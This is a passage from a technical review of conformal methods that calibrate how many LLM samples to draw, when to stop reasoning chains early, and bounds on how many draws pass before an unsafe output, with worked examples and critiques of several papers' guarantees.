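Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with its own model and grading function.

| Task and data | Model | An answer is admissible if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | A vision transformer that reads the image, joined to GPT-2 small, which writes the text; trained on 176,078 X-rays | CheXbert, a model that labels reports for 14 conditions, gives it exactly the same labels as the radiologist's report |
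| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | T5-XL, with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the task | its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is above 0.35 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B with 32 example questions in its prompt and no further training | it matches a listed answer exactly, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation |

These automatic graders substitute for human judgement. The guarantee still holds if a grader's only errors are rejecting good answers, because the true loss is then never higher than the measured loss.

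They set aside 2,000 examples per task to train scoring functions that needed it and another 2,000 to compare them. They ran 100 trials on the remaining examples, which numbered between 7,490 and 15,658 per task. In each trial they split these examples randomly, using 10% to find the Pareto frontier, 20% for the fixed-sequence test and 70% to measure the results, with δ fixed at 0.05.

On all three tasks, the average loss often matched the target and never exceeded it. With the maximum and the sum, it stayed close to the target, so the method used most of the error it was allowed. This was possible because the calibration sets were large. Even the smallest final test, on news summaries, used 1,498 examples. At a target of 30%, a combination passes that test if its observed loss is at most about 28%, a safety margin of only two percentage points.

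An average over trials is a fairly weak check on the guarantee. The guarantee allows about 5 in 100 calibration sets to give a rule that exceeds the target, but the average could stay below the target even if many more did. The trials also reshuffle the same examples, so they are not independent. The proof is better evidence for the guarantee, and the experiments are more useful for showing how much sampling it requires.

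Quach and colleagues measured set size and excess draws across the range of achievable targets. On TriviaQA, sets chosen with the maximum or the sum were less than half as large as those chosen by count. On the two tasks with longer texts, choosing by count gave sets of competitive size but drew too many answers for easy questions and too few for hard ones. On those tasks, using the maximum wasted far fewer draws than using the sum or the count.

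Kladny and colleagues later ran the method on versions of the same tasks, with 600 calibration questions and a 30% target, and repeated each calibration 300 times. They used a smaller model for the trivia questions, Llama-2 7B, and a more lenient grader for the X-rays. The average number of answers in the returned set was:

| Task | Count | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
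| X-ray reports | 18.2 | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| News summaries | 15.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Part of the size comes from how they set up the comparison. Their 30% target was for the risk averaged over calibration sets. If the risk is at most α₁ except with probability δ, the average risk is at most α₁ + δ − α₁δ. With δ = 0.05, keeping this bound at 30% would require running the sampler at a stricter target of α₁ = 26.3%. They searched over such pairs of α₁ and δ and used the one that came closest to 30%.

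The large sets in the count column are probably due more to the calibration than to counting. The count version's error stayed well below the target even with 1,200 calibration questions, so it returned more answers than necessary. When Kladny and colleagues calibrated a plain count with split conformal prediction, without any filtering, the average set had 6.7 X-ray reports or 3.9 news summaries. That procedure gives only the average guarantee, but the difference in guarantee alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in set size. The maximum's advantage over the sum on news summaries is more convincing, since both went through the same calibration.

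For trivia questions, the sets are small enough to be useful. It is less clear how a radiologist would use a set of fourteen draft reports that includes an acceptable one only about 70% of the time. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and a better model would give smaller sets.

### Picking out sentences that are individually correct

A long answer that is wrong as a whole can still contain correct statements. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second procedure, which splits the returned answers into sentences, gives each sentence a confidence score and highlights those above a fourth threshold. A sentence counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score against some sentence of the human reference is at least 0.4. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the procedure highlights no incorrect sentence for at least 1 − α of questions. Highlighting nothing would also satisfy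 this guarantee, so they choose the certified threshold that highlights the most sentences. They calibrate on all 20 draws for each question, which include every sentence the sampler could return, wherever it stops. The two guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. A separate classifier picked out more sentences at the same risk than the model's own token probabilities did, probably because those probabilities depend on the preceding text and can be low for a correct sentence that follows a wrong one. In the first X-ray run, the procedure highlighted the statement that the outline of the heart was normal and left out the misplaced scarring, and in the second it highlighted nothing.

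### Why the cap limits the risk target

The sampler chooses each set it returns from the first 20 draws, so the set can contain an admissible answer only if those draws do. No combination of thresholds can therefore have a lower risk than keeping all 20. If the model produces nothing admissible in 20 draws for 27% of questions, the sampler cannot meet a 20% target. If a single draw is wrong for 60% of questions, returning the first answer already meets any target of 60% or more. Useful targets lie between these two rates, and Quach and colleagues note that a smaller cap on the number of draws narrows the range.

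In practice the range is a little narrower still, because a combination passes its test only if its measured risk is below the target by some margin. Suppose the best combination has a true risk of 27%, the final test uses 400 questions, and δ = 0.05. For a 30% target, the test allows at most 104 losses, or 26%, so the combination passes only about 35% of the time. For a 35% target, it passes about 96% of the time.

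Kladny and colleagues saw the same pattern on X-ray reports. With the sum as the stopping signal and a cap of 20, calibration failed to certify any combination in 24% of repeats at a 30% target, but in 1.7% at a 35% target. Lowering the cap from 20 to 10 raised the failure rate at the 30% target to 82%. The same change raised the failure rate from 2% to 21% on news summaries and from zero to 2% on trivia questions.

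The grader also affects the range. When Kladny and colleagues required all 14 CheXbert labels to match, as in the original experiment, only about 30% of examples were admissible, so they loosened the criterion. A strict grader can reject many drafts over small differences in wording. For one article, about boat debris from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, the first admissible summary came on the nineteenth draw and differed from the rejected sixteenth by only a few words. A cap of 10 draws would have ended sampling before it produced an admissible summary.

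A higher cap extends the range downwards, but the user has to grade more answers for every calibration question, and the deployed sampler may run to the cap on questions where the signal never reaches its threshold. The user can't avoid the extra grading by calibrating with a low cap and deploying with a high one, because the guarantee covers only the sampler as calibrated. Quach and colleagues suggest choosing the cap on separate development data, taking into account the largest number of samples the user would accept for one question. A higher cap doesn't help with questions the model cannot answer at all, which later methods treat separately.

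## Calibrating the number of samples

The sampler of Quach and colleagues scores the answers to decide when to stop. A user can instead calibrate the number of samples directly, which also makes it easier to see when no feasible number is enough.

### One budget for every question

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) chooses a single sampling budget for all questions. The user sets a cap M, the most samples they are willing to draw per question, then draws M answers to each calibration question and grades them. For each budget s from 1 to M, they count the questions whose first s answers include no admissible one. From that count, they compute the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper confidence bound on the true miscoverage at that budget. They then choose the smallest budget whose bound is at most α.

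Suppose there are 200 calibration questions, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Samples per question | Questions with no admissible answer | Observed miscoverage | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| 6 | 15 | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 7 | 13 | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |

The user should draw eight samples per question. They don't need a correction for trying many budgets, because an extra sample cannot turn a success into a miss.

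If the cap had been seven, no budget would have passed. SAFER then abstains, which means that it declares the target out of reach for this model and cap. It does this for the target as a whole and not for individual questions, so the user has to accept a higher α, raise the cap or find a better model. (More calibration questions could also help if the bound is only just too high.)

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. They used half of the questions for calibration, and the test error of the chosen budgets stayed below every target they tried. An earlier method, TRON, also calibrates the number of samples, but it doesn't account for questions that the model fails to answer within the cap. TRON's test error on TriviaQA with the model OpenChat-3.5 was above 6% when the target was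 3%.

### Adding a filter, and how the errors combine

Eight samples may include several bad answers, so SAFER filters them with a second calibrated threshold. It scores each answer's uncertainty as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to its text, and removes answers that score above the threshold.

To set this threshold, the user keeps only the calibration questions that have an admissible answer within the chosen budget (188 of the 200 in the example). The loss for a question is 1 if the filter removes every admissible answer and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control then picks the strictest threshold that meets a second risk target, β. With β = 0.1, the filter may fail on at most 17 of the 188 questions.

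Let a be the probability that the samples contain no admissible answer, and b the probability that the filter removes every admissible answer when there was at least one. The final set fails if sampling fails, or if sampling succeeds and the filter fails, so

P(failure) = a + (1 − a)b = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

This increases with both a and b. If a ≤ α and b ≤ β, it is therefore at most

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ.

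With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limit is 14.5%. This is slightly below the 15% sum of the two targets because the filter can't remove an answer that the model never produced.

Wang and colleagues state that this limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, but their proof doesn't fully support that. Conformal risk control bounds b only on average over calibration sets, so b can exceed β for a particular set. A user who wants the stricter guarantee could test the filter with the exact binomial method on fresh calibration questions. Both bounds would then hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

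In the experiments, the combined error stayed under the limit. On TriviaQA with α = 5% and β = 10%, it averaged between 12.5% and 13.8% for the five models. On CoQA with α = 25% and the same β, the limit was 32.5% and the averages ranged from 27% to 31%.

The benefit of filtering looks modest. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, it reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5, while the permitted error rose from 5% to 14.5%. A user who can accept 14.5% error could instead skip the filter and calibrate the budget to that target, which would also give smaller sets and require fewer samples.

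### Sequential greedy filtering

Kladny and colleagues proposed sequential greedy filtering, which extends the same product to three stages. The model first draws answers until a stopping signal passes a threshold. A diversity filter then builds a smaller set. It starts with a random answer and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen, until the next would be too similar. Finally, a quality filter takes the remaining answers from best to worst and stops when quality falls too low.

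The final set contains an admissible answer only if all three stages succeed. If a 30% target failure rate is divided equally among them, each stage may fail on 11.2% of the questions that reach it with an admissible answer, since 0.888³ ≈ 0.7. Each stage has only one threshold, so split conformal prediction can set it without searching over combinations of thresholds. On the X-ray reports, one calibration took 0.07 seconds of computing, compared with 114 seconds for the sampler of Quach and colleagues.

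Every stage builds its set one answer at a time, so grading can stop at the first admissible answer. But each stage needs its own calibration questions, which leaves fewer for each threshold.

With the sum as the stopping signal, Kladny and colleagues needed 2.9 graded answers per trivia question and 3.5 per news article, compared with 6.6 and 20 for the older sampler. Their sets were also between half and three-fifths as large, averaging 1.2 answers for trivia, 7.4 for X-ray reports and 3.7 for news summaries. The older sampler sometimes returned smaller sets when it used the maximum as its signal. Its guarantee is stricter, which accounts for part of the difference.

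The filters act after sampling, so they reduce how much the user reads but not how much the model generates. The deployed sampler can continue past the calibration cap because nobody grades its answers. But when too many calibration questions have no admissible answer within the cap, the sampling threshold becomes infinite and the method rejects the calibration. This happened in 20% of repeats on X-ray reports and 6% on news summaries.

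### A separate budget for each question

SAFER draws as many samples for an easy question as for a hard one. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generative Prediction Sets, a method that predicts the number of samples for each question before drawing any.

The method trains a predictor to estimate p, the chance that one sample is admissible, from the question alone. Putting this estimate into the formula for a known p, ln α / ln(1 − p), gives a predicted number of samples, which is then corrected for the predictor's errors. For each calibration question, the method counts how many samples beyond the predicted number it took to get the first admissible answer, recording zero if no extra samples were needed. Split conformal prediction turns these counts into a single correction, which the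 method adds to every prediction.

Suppose α is 10%, the correction is 4 and the cap is 25. A question with an estimated p of 0.3 gets 7 + 4 = 11 samples. A question with an estimated p of 0.1 would need 22 + 4 = 26, which exceeds the cap, so the method abstains on it and still answers others. If the predictor doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones, the correction can grow so large that the method abstains on every question.

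Shahrokhi and colleagues tested this on MATH with GPT-4o-mini, which solved about 85% of the problems within 25 samples. The sampler of Quach and colleagues certified no setting at targets below 20%, and certified one every time only at targets of 25% or more. With a predictor that used the internal activations of a smaller model, Phi-2, the new method could answer some questions at a target of about 10%. At least 45% of the questions got a finite set containing an admissible answer. The method did worse on MBPP, a set of programming problems, probably because the predictor had only 150 training examples.

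Abstentions count as successes under this guarantee. If the method has a 10% error target and abstains on half of the questions, its error rate on the other half can be as high as 20%. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. To compare the two methods fairly, Shahrokhi and colleagues adjusted their own target to match the stricter guarantee.

### Estimating the answers not yet seen

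The samples also help show whether to continue. If a model keeps repeating a few answers, another draw will probably repeat one of them, but if nearly every draw is different, the model can probably produce many more answers. The *missing mass* is the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared.

The standard estimate goes back to Good and Turing's cryptographic work in the Second World War, as Skorski (2021) recounts in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. It is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. Suppose a model names the year the Eiffel Tower opened ten times:

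| Answer | Times drawn |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 4 |
| 1887 | 2 |
| 1890 | 2 |
| 1888 | 1 |
| 1900 | 1 |

Two answers, 1888 and 1900, appeared only once in the ten draws, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%. This is because each of the ten draws was equally likely to come last, and the last draw would have given a new answer only if it was 1888 or 1900.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate in a method for deciding when to stop. The paper also estimates how much one more draw would reduce the missing mass. An answer with probability p first appears on draw t + 1 with probability p(1 − p)^t, and that draw removes p from the missing mass. The expected reduction from draw t + 1 is therefore the sum of p²(1 − p)^t over all answers. The expected number of answers seen exactly twice in t draws is the sum of (t(t − 1)/2) p²(1 − p)^(t−2),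 which is nearly t²/2 times the expected reduction. If N₂ answers have appeared exactly twice, the estimated reduction is thus 2N₂/t². In the example it is 4/100, so an eleventh draw should lower the missing mass from about 20% to about 16%.

The model keeps answering a question until this estimated gain falls below a threshold. The threshold is the same for all questions and is set so that the average number of draws fits the user's budget. A common threshold makes sense because each extra draw on a question gains less than the one before. If the next draw were worth more on one question than on another, moving a draw from the second question to the first would reduce the total missing mass.

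When sampling ends, the method must determine whether the answers seen are enough. Noorani and colleagues add an artificial answer, "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model has not given. A set that includes it always counts as correct but gives the user almost no information. Each answer the model gave scores one minus its estimated probability, as in the multiple-choice example, and Everything Else scores two minus the missing mass. Split conformal prediction then sets the cutoff.

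Everything Else always scores at least 1, so it enters a set only when the cutoff is at least 1, and then on the questions with the most missing mass. In the Eiffel Tower example it scores 1.8, so a cutoff of 1.6 would leave it out. On a question with a missing mass of 50% it would score 1.5, so the same cutoff would include it and make the set uninformative. If sampling misses the right answer on 25% of questions and α is 10%, the uninformative sets have to cover about three-fifths of those misses.

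On GSM8K, with answers from Mixtral-8x7B and a 95% coverage target, 16.5% of the new method's sets were uninformative, compared with 70.4% for the sampler of Quach and colleagues and 61% for sequential greedy filtering, with the same average number of draws. In the same order, the figures were 7%, 40% and 38% on questions about geometric shapes with a 60% target, and 25%, 32% and 51% on questions about dates with a 70% target. These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because Noorani and colleagues had to add Everything Else to the other two, which were not designed for it. The datasets were also small, with 250 or 300 questions each, and the 16.5% had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across random splits.

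The coverage guarantee holds even when estimates of the missing mass are poor, but the number of uninformative sets depends on how good they are. With few draws, the estimates are poor. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at about 0.61/n for n draws, which corresponds to a typical error of about 25 percentage points with ten draws. The estimated gain from another draw can be more obviously wrong. If the first three answers all differ, the formula puts the gain at zero because no answer has appeared twice, even though the estimated missing mass is 100%. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that estimation is difficult with very few draws.

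Differences in wording can also make the missing mass look too large. If "1889" and "it opened in 1889" count as different answers, more answers are seen only once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes this problem for paraphrases. Noorani and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to group answers with the same meaning. Even a perfect estimate measures only the chance that the model will give a new answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has almost no missing mass.

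*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (June 2026) calibrates the distribution of outputs instead of a stopping rule. It restricts the model to responses whose confidence score passes a calibrated threshold, and counts abstaining as a possible response so that a response is always available.

### How many samples before an unsafe one

The problem is reversed for unsafe outputs, because more samples give the model more chances to produce one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies T, the number of draws up to and including the first unsafe output for a prompt. The goal is to find a lower bound L for each prompt such that T ≥ L for at least 90% of prompts. For those prompts, the first L − 1 outputs are all safe.

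If each output were independently unsafe with a known probability p, the user could draw up to ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p) outputs. With p = 1/1,000 and α = 0.1, the limit is 105. Davidov and colleagues don't assume independence between outputs, so their definition also covers an attacker who changes tactics after each attempt.

T is hard to measure because unsafe outputs are rare. With p = 1/1,000, a hundred draws contain no unsafe output about 90% of the time, and the user learns only that T is above 100. Statisticians call such a record *censored*, like the record of a patient who is still alive when a clinical trial ends. Dropping the censored prompts would make the model look more dangerous than it is, and treating them as permanently safe would hide the rare failures.

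Davidov and colleagues therefore use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such records. They train a model to predict the distribution of T from the prompt, then use calibration to choose how cautious a bound to take from it. To check a bound of 200 for one prompt, they need to know only whether an unsafe output came before the 200th draw. If they stopped at 100 with no unsafe output, they would not know this, and draws beyond 200 would not help them check the bound.

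Fully checking every calibration prompt would take too many draws, so the method checks a random subset. A prompt with probability π of being checked gets a weight of 1/π, to account for similar prompts that were skipped. Large weights make the estimated error rate noisy, so the probabilities are chosen to minimise the average weight for a fixed total number of draws. If no probability reaches 1, π is proportional to one over the square root of the number of draws the prompt needs. A prompt that needs 400 draws is therefore half as likely to be checked as one that needs 100, and counts twice as much if it is. The allocation may depend on the prompt but not on the outputs, since extending a check because the early outputs looked suspicious would invalidate the weights.

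Their theorem allows coverage to fall below the target by up to

√( (2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. With 20,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is 3.2 percentage points if every weight is 1, but 17.5 points if weights can reach 10. To limit γ, they cap the longest bound that they will check.

The main experiment used about 30 million completions, generated by Llama 3.2 1B from the 99,442 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier, Detoxify, labelled the toxic completions. With a coverage target of 90%, the optimised allocation stayed close to that at every budget tested, and its bounds became higher and more useful as the budget grew. A simpler allocation that ignored the prompt gave invalid bounds at small budgets, and the uncalibrated predictions were too cautious.

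Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bounds to set usage limits and to identify prompts that need stronger safety checks. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all prompts and may not hold for a group selected by its bounds. If an operator relaxed the checks on the prompts with the highest bounds, more than 10% of those prompts could produce an unsafe output before reaching their bound.

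## Stopping a single chain of reasoning early

A reasoning model writes one long chain of reasoning and answers only at the end. A rule for stopping early therefore needs a way to get the answer the model would give if it stopped at that point.

### Asking for a provisional answer

Dong and colleagues get a *provisional answer* by interrupting the model. They take the question and the reasoning so far, add the marker that normally closes the reasoning and the words "Final answer:", and let the model continue with its most probable token each time. They keep the text up to the first line break, or at most 48 tokens. They do this on a copy of the chain, so if the rule doesn't stop the reasoning, the model resumes exactly where it was. They get the answer of full reasoning in the same way at the end of the chain, so early and final answers differ only in how much reasoning came before them.

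In one of their records, Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, gets a question about two people's ages. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the model has to give Allen's age ten years from now. Allen is 99 today, so the right answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its provisional answers along the way were:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
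|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model had the right answer after 512 tokens and spent the second half of its reasoning confirming it. Each provisional answer took only four or five tokens to write. Long confirmation like this seems common. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which provisional answers on mathematics benchmarks typically stopped changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps.

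The stopping rule can't check answers against the correct one, 109, so it has to rely on a stopping signal. One such signal is agreement between successive answers. In this example, a rule that stopped at the first two matching answers would have stopped at 128 tokens and returned 99, Allen's present age. A rule that required three matching answers would have returned 109, but only after 1,024 tokens, when stopping saved almost nothing. Other rules use the model's confidence in its provisional answer, or its internal activity.

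### Predicting whether the answer has settled

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) decide when to stop using the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. They treat the reasoning as a tree, in which each step either adds a new idea or revisits an old one. The model can stop when the tree stops growing. Nobody can observe the tree directly, so they train probes, small classifiers that estimate a yes-or-no property from the hidden states.

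They divide the chain into steps at blank lines, using only sections that contain "wait" or "but", since these words often mark a change of direction. For each step they average the hidden states of the last layer over its tokens and compress the result to 256 numbers. A linear probe then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. They tried three targets for the probe to predict:

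- the model would answer correctly if it stopped now;
- its answer now is the same as its answer after full reasoning;
- the step attempts an answer and contains no new idea.

The third signal is the estimated probability that a step attempts an answer multiplied by the estimated probability that it contains nothing new. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, the signal is 0.63. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the training labels by grading provisional answers, comparing them with final ones and judging whether each step contained anything new. The second target, which Wu and colleagues call consistency, compares two answers from the same model, so neither training nor calibration needs an answer key.

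One of their test questions asks for the remainder when the 1,994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. The model took 48 steps. The consistency probe gave 0.34 at step 37 and 0.72 at step 38, where the model first reached the right answer, 63. The model then generated text doubting this result, and the score fell to 0.65 and then 0.48. When the model reached 63 again in step 41, the score rose to 0.99. Applied to these scores, a threshold of 0.7 would have cut the last ten steps and a threshold of 0.8 the last seven. The deployed rule reacts more slowly because it averages the score over ten steps before comparing it with the threshold.

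To set the threshold, Wu and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing with binomial p-values, starting from the highest threshold.

### A fractional loss in a test for whole ones

The binomial test requires a loss of 0 or 1 on each question, but the loss that Wu and colleagues define is a fraction. If f is the probe's estimate when the reasoning stops, the loss for the consistency version is

- 1 − f if the answer matches the final one;
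- f if it does not.

A stop at f = 0.8 therefore has a loss of 0.2 or 0.8. Putting the sum of such losses into the binomial formula isn't valid in general, because the formula ignores the fractional part and so counts a total of 0.99 as zero.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. With 59 calibration questions and α = δ = 5%, a setting passes if its total loss is below 1. Suppose a setting has a loss of 0.99 on 5.1% of questions and no loss on the rest. Its risk is 5.05%, just over the target, so the test is supposed to pass it at most 5% of the time. But it passes whenever at most one of the 59 questions has a loss, which happens about 19% of the time.

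Real losses are unlikely to be so unfavourable, and a valid test is only slightly stricter. Wu and colleagues had 450 calibration questions. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, the binomial formula accepts any total loss below 35, while Bentkus's p-value, which allows fractional losses, accepts totals up to 31.

A bigger problem is that the fractional loss measures the probe's error, not the answer's. If a chain runs to its end with f = 0.3, its loss is 0.7, even though it returns the final answer by definition. The risk can therefore exceed α even when every chain runs to its end. The fractional risk still limits how often the model stops early on an answer it would later have changed. The model stops early only when f is at least λ, so each of these mistakes has a loss of at least λ, and they can affect at most a share α/λ of questions. With α = 10% and λ = 0.8, that is 12.5%.

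The published formula also uses the same number for both the risk target and the level of the test. A user who applied it as written and raised the target to 50% would also accept a 50% chance that the guarantee fails.

These problems disappear if the loss is 1 when the answer at the stopping point is wrong (or differs from the final answer) and 0 otherwise. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this change in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, a follow-up by a team that includes all four original authors. They also keep the risk target separate from the failure probability, and note that fractional losses would need a different p-value.

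### Results on held-out questions

Wu and colleagues tested their probes on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions with reasoning written by the large model DeepSeek-R1. They used 500 questions for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. They ran the probes on three open models: QwQ 32B, and versions of Qwen 32B and Llama 70B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For all three, the probes cut reasoning tokens by more than half with little effect on accuracy. The largest reduction without a loss of accuracy was 60%.

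These figures are encouraging but imprecise. With 50 test questions, one question changes accuracy by two percentage points, and each result comes from a single run. Wu and colleagues also split the questions in dataset order instead of shuffling them, so the calibration and test questions may not be exchangeable.

The consistency and no-new-idea probes stayed within their error targets fairly well when those targets were below 10%, and less reliably above that. The correctness probe was overconfident, especially at strict targets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to questions the model never answers correctly, which appeared in the test set but not in the calibration data. Every stopping point gives a wrong answer on those questions, so even the strictest threshold cannot prevent an error. The consistency probe avoids this problem because stopping at the end of the chain always gives an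 answer that matches the final one.

Overfitting, where a probe learns accidents of its training data, is a less convincing explanation, because the consistency probe's ability to rank steps dropped about as much as the correctness probe's, yet the consistency probe was much better calibrated. On a standard measure of this ability, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the correctness probe fell from about 0.94 on the training questions to between 0.77 and 0.85 on the calibration questions. The consistency probe fell from between 0.92 and 0.95 to between 0.70 and 0.79.

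Consistency is a weaker guarantee than correctness. A stopping rule can meet a consistency target while returning many wrong answers, provided the model would have given the same wrong answers at the end. Stopping on a right answer also counts as an error if the model would later have abandoned it.

Zhou and colleagues retested the original probes on a larger collection of 5,000 problems, with 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Their main model was Qwen2.5-32B, and they fixed δ at 5%.

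| Risk target | Correctness probe: steps saved | Correctness probe: test error | Consistency probe: steps saved | Consistency probe: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.0% | 5.5% | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 38.0% | 10.5% | 34.5% | 9.8% |
| 15% | 51.2% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 20.8% | 57.3% | 19.7% |

Savings near 60% now came only at a target of about 20%. The correctness probe's test error was slightly above the target in every row. To pass the statistical test at a 10% target, a threshold can fail on just over 8% of about 1,000 calibration questions at most, so a test error of 10.5% is higher than expected. Chance could explain the difference, and the four rows are not independent evidence because they all use the same test problems.

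This measure of error is lenient for two reasons. Zhou and colleagues excluded problems that the model never solved, which removes the main cause of the correctness probe's overconfidence. They also counted every step after the first right answer as right, even if the model had since switched to a wrong one. An operator who returned the answers to users would see errors both from unsolved problems and from these switches.

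### A second exit for hopeless questions

A consistency probe can stop a chain early if the model has settled on a wrong answer. If the answer keeps changing, the probe's signal stays low, so the model uses its whole budget. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stopping rule for such questions.

Their rule watches a signal such as the average log-probability of the tokens in the provisional answer, smoothed over time. When the signal reaches an *upper threshold*, λ₊, the model stops and returns its provisional answer. When the signal falls below a *lower threshold*, the model stops without answering, and the question can go to a human expert or another system. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, since confidence should grow if the reasoning is getting anywhere:

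λ₋(t) = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω_t − sB))).

Here ω_t is the number of tokens used by step t and B is the maximum budget. The curve rises from about l to about u. The parameter c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets where the rise occurs. A natural choice for u is the upper threshold.

Suppose B is 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.001. The signal has to be at least 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.24 after 4,000, 0.66 after 6,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. If the signal stays at 0.3, generation stops after about 4,300 tokens, leaving more than half of the budget unused.

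### Separate losses for the two exits

Each exit can go wrong in its own way, so Wang and colleagues give each its own loss. Let T be the number of steps in full reasoning, f_t the provisional answer at step t and y* the right answer. If the chain stops at step t, the losses are

- upper exit: ℓ₊ = 1 if f_t ≠ y*, and 0 otherwise;
- lower exit: ℓ₋ = (number of steps k from t to T with f_k = y*) / (T − t + 1).

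Each loss is 0 if the chain doesn't stop at that exit. The lower loss is the share of remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer.

The seven provisional answers in the age problem can serve as seven steps. A rule that returns the third answer, 112, has an upper loss of 1. A rule that gives up at that step has a lower loss of 3/5, because three of the five answers from that point on are right. The lower loss averages over the remaining steps, so an occasional lucky guess barely raises it. If a model would have been right at one of 1,000 remaining steps, giving up has a lower loss of 0.001.

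Two further losses measure wasted computation. With t′ as the first step at which the answer is right, they are

- upper exit: max(0, t − t′) / T;
- lower exit: (number of steps up to t with a wrong answer) / T.

In the age problem, t′ = 5. Returning the answer at step 6 wastes 1/7 of the steps, and giving up at step 3 has a waste of 3/7. A chain that runs to the end without ever finding the right answer has a waste of 1. The guarantee doesn't cover these losses, which are used only to choose among the settings that are safe enough.

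### Choosing the thresholds

For either exit, the selection algorithm is as follows:

1. For each signal and each candidate threshold, compute the average error loss on the calibration questions.
2. Add the simple Hoeffding correction, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), as a margin for chance.
3. Keep the combinations whose total is at most α.
4. Choose the one that wastes the least computation, or return nothing if none is left.

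With two exits, Wang and colleagues first choose the upper threshold for one risk target, then hold it fixed and choose the shape of the lower threshold for another. They report that this worked as well in practice as searching over all pairs, though with less theoretical rigour.

This margin suits the fractional losses of the lower exit, but it is 17 percentage points with 50 calibration questions and δ = 5%. Even a setting that makes no errors therefore cannot meet a target below 17%. For the upper exit, whose loss is always 0 or 1, an exact binomial bound would allow targets down to about 6%. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, ran the method with 50 calibration questions and found calibration infeasible at strict targets.

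The margin holds for a single combination fixed in advance, but the algorithm searches over many. For one signal, upper confidence bounds need no further correction if a threshold is accepted only when all the more cautious ones also pass. The published algorithm leaves out this check. Choosing among four signals also means dividing δ by four, which would widen the margin from 17 to 21 points. A union bound over 400 combinations would widen it to 30 points. Wang and colleagues mention the union bound but use the simpler margin in their experiments.

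### Monotone risks and interacting thresholds

Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it assumes that both risks are monotone in the settings and that adding the lower threshold doesn't affect the risk of the upper one. These assumptions concern the true risks, so checking them rigorously takes a large sample.

Monotonicity is plausible on average for the upper threshold, because a higher threshold usually means more reasoning and fewer confident errors. However, further reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a right answer and become confident in a wrong one.

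The assumption that the risk moves in one direction is harder to justify for the slope c of the lower threshold, because a steeper curve abandons fewer questions early on and more in the second half. In the example with a budget of 10,000 tokens, doubling c to 0.002 lowers the required signal after 4,000 tokens from 0.24 to 0.11, but raises it after 6,000 tokens from 0.66 to 0.79. If u equals the upper threshold and c is very large, the model gives up on every question that it hasn't answered by the halfway point. Nothing guarantees that the risk only rises or only falls as c increases. A user could avoid the assumption by listing a few curves in advance and testing each with a union bound.

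Whether adding the lower threshold can increase the error rate depends on how the user measures it. The upper loss averages over all questions, and giving up on a question can only prevent a confident wrong answer, so the lower threshold can't raise the share of all questions that end in one. It can raise the error rate among the questions that the model answers. Wang and colleagues show that this happens exactly when the lower threshold removes a smaller share of the wrong answers (p_i) than of the right ones (p_c).

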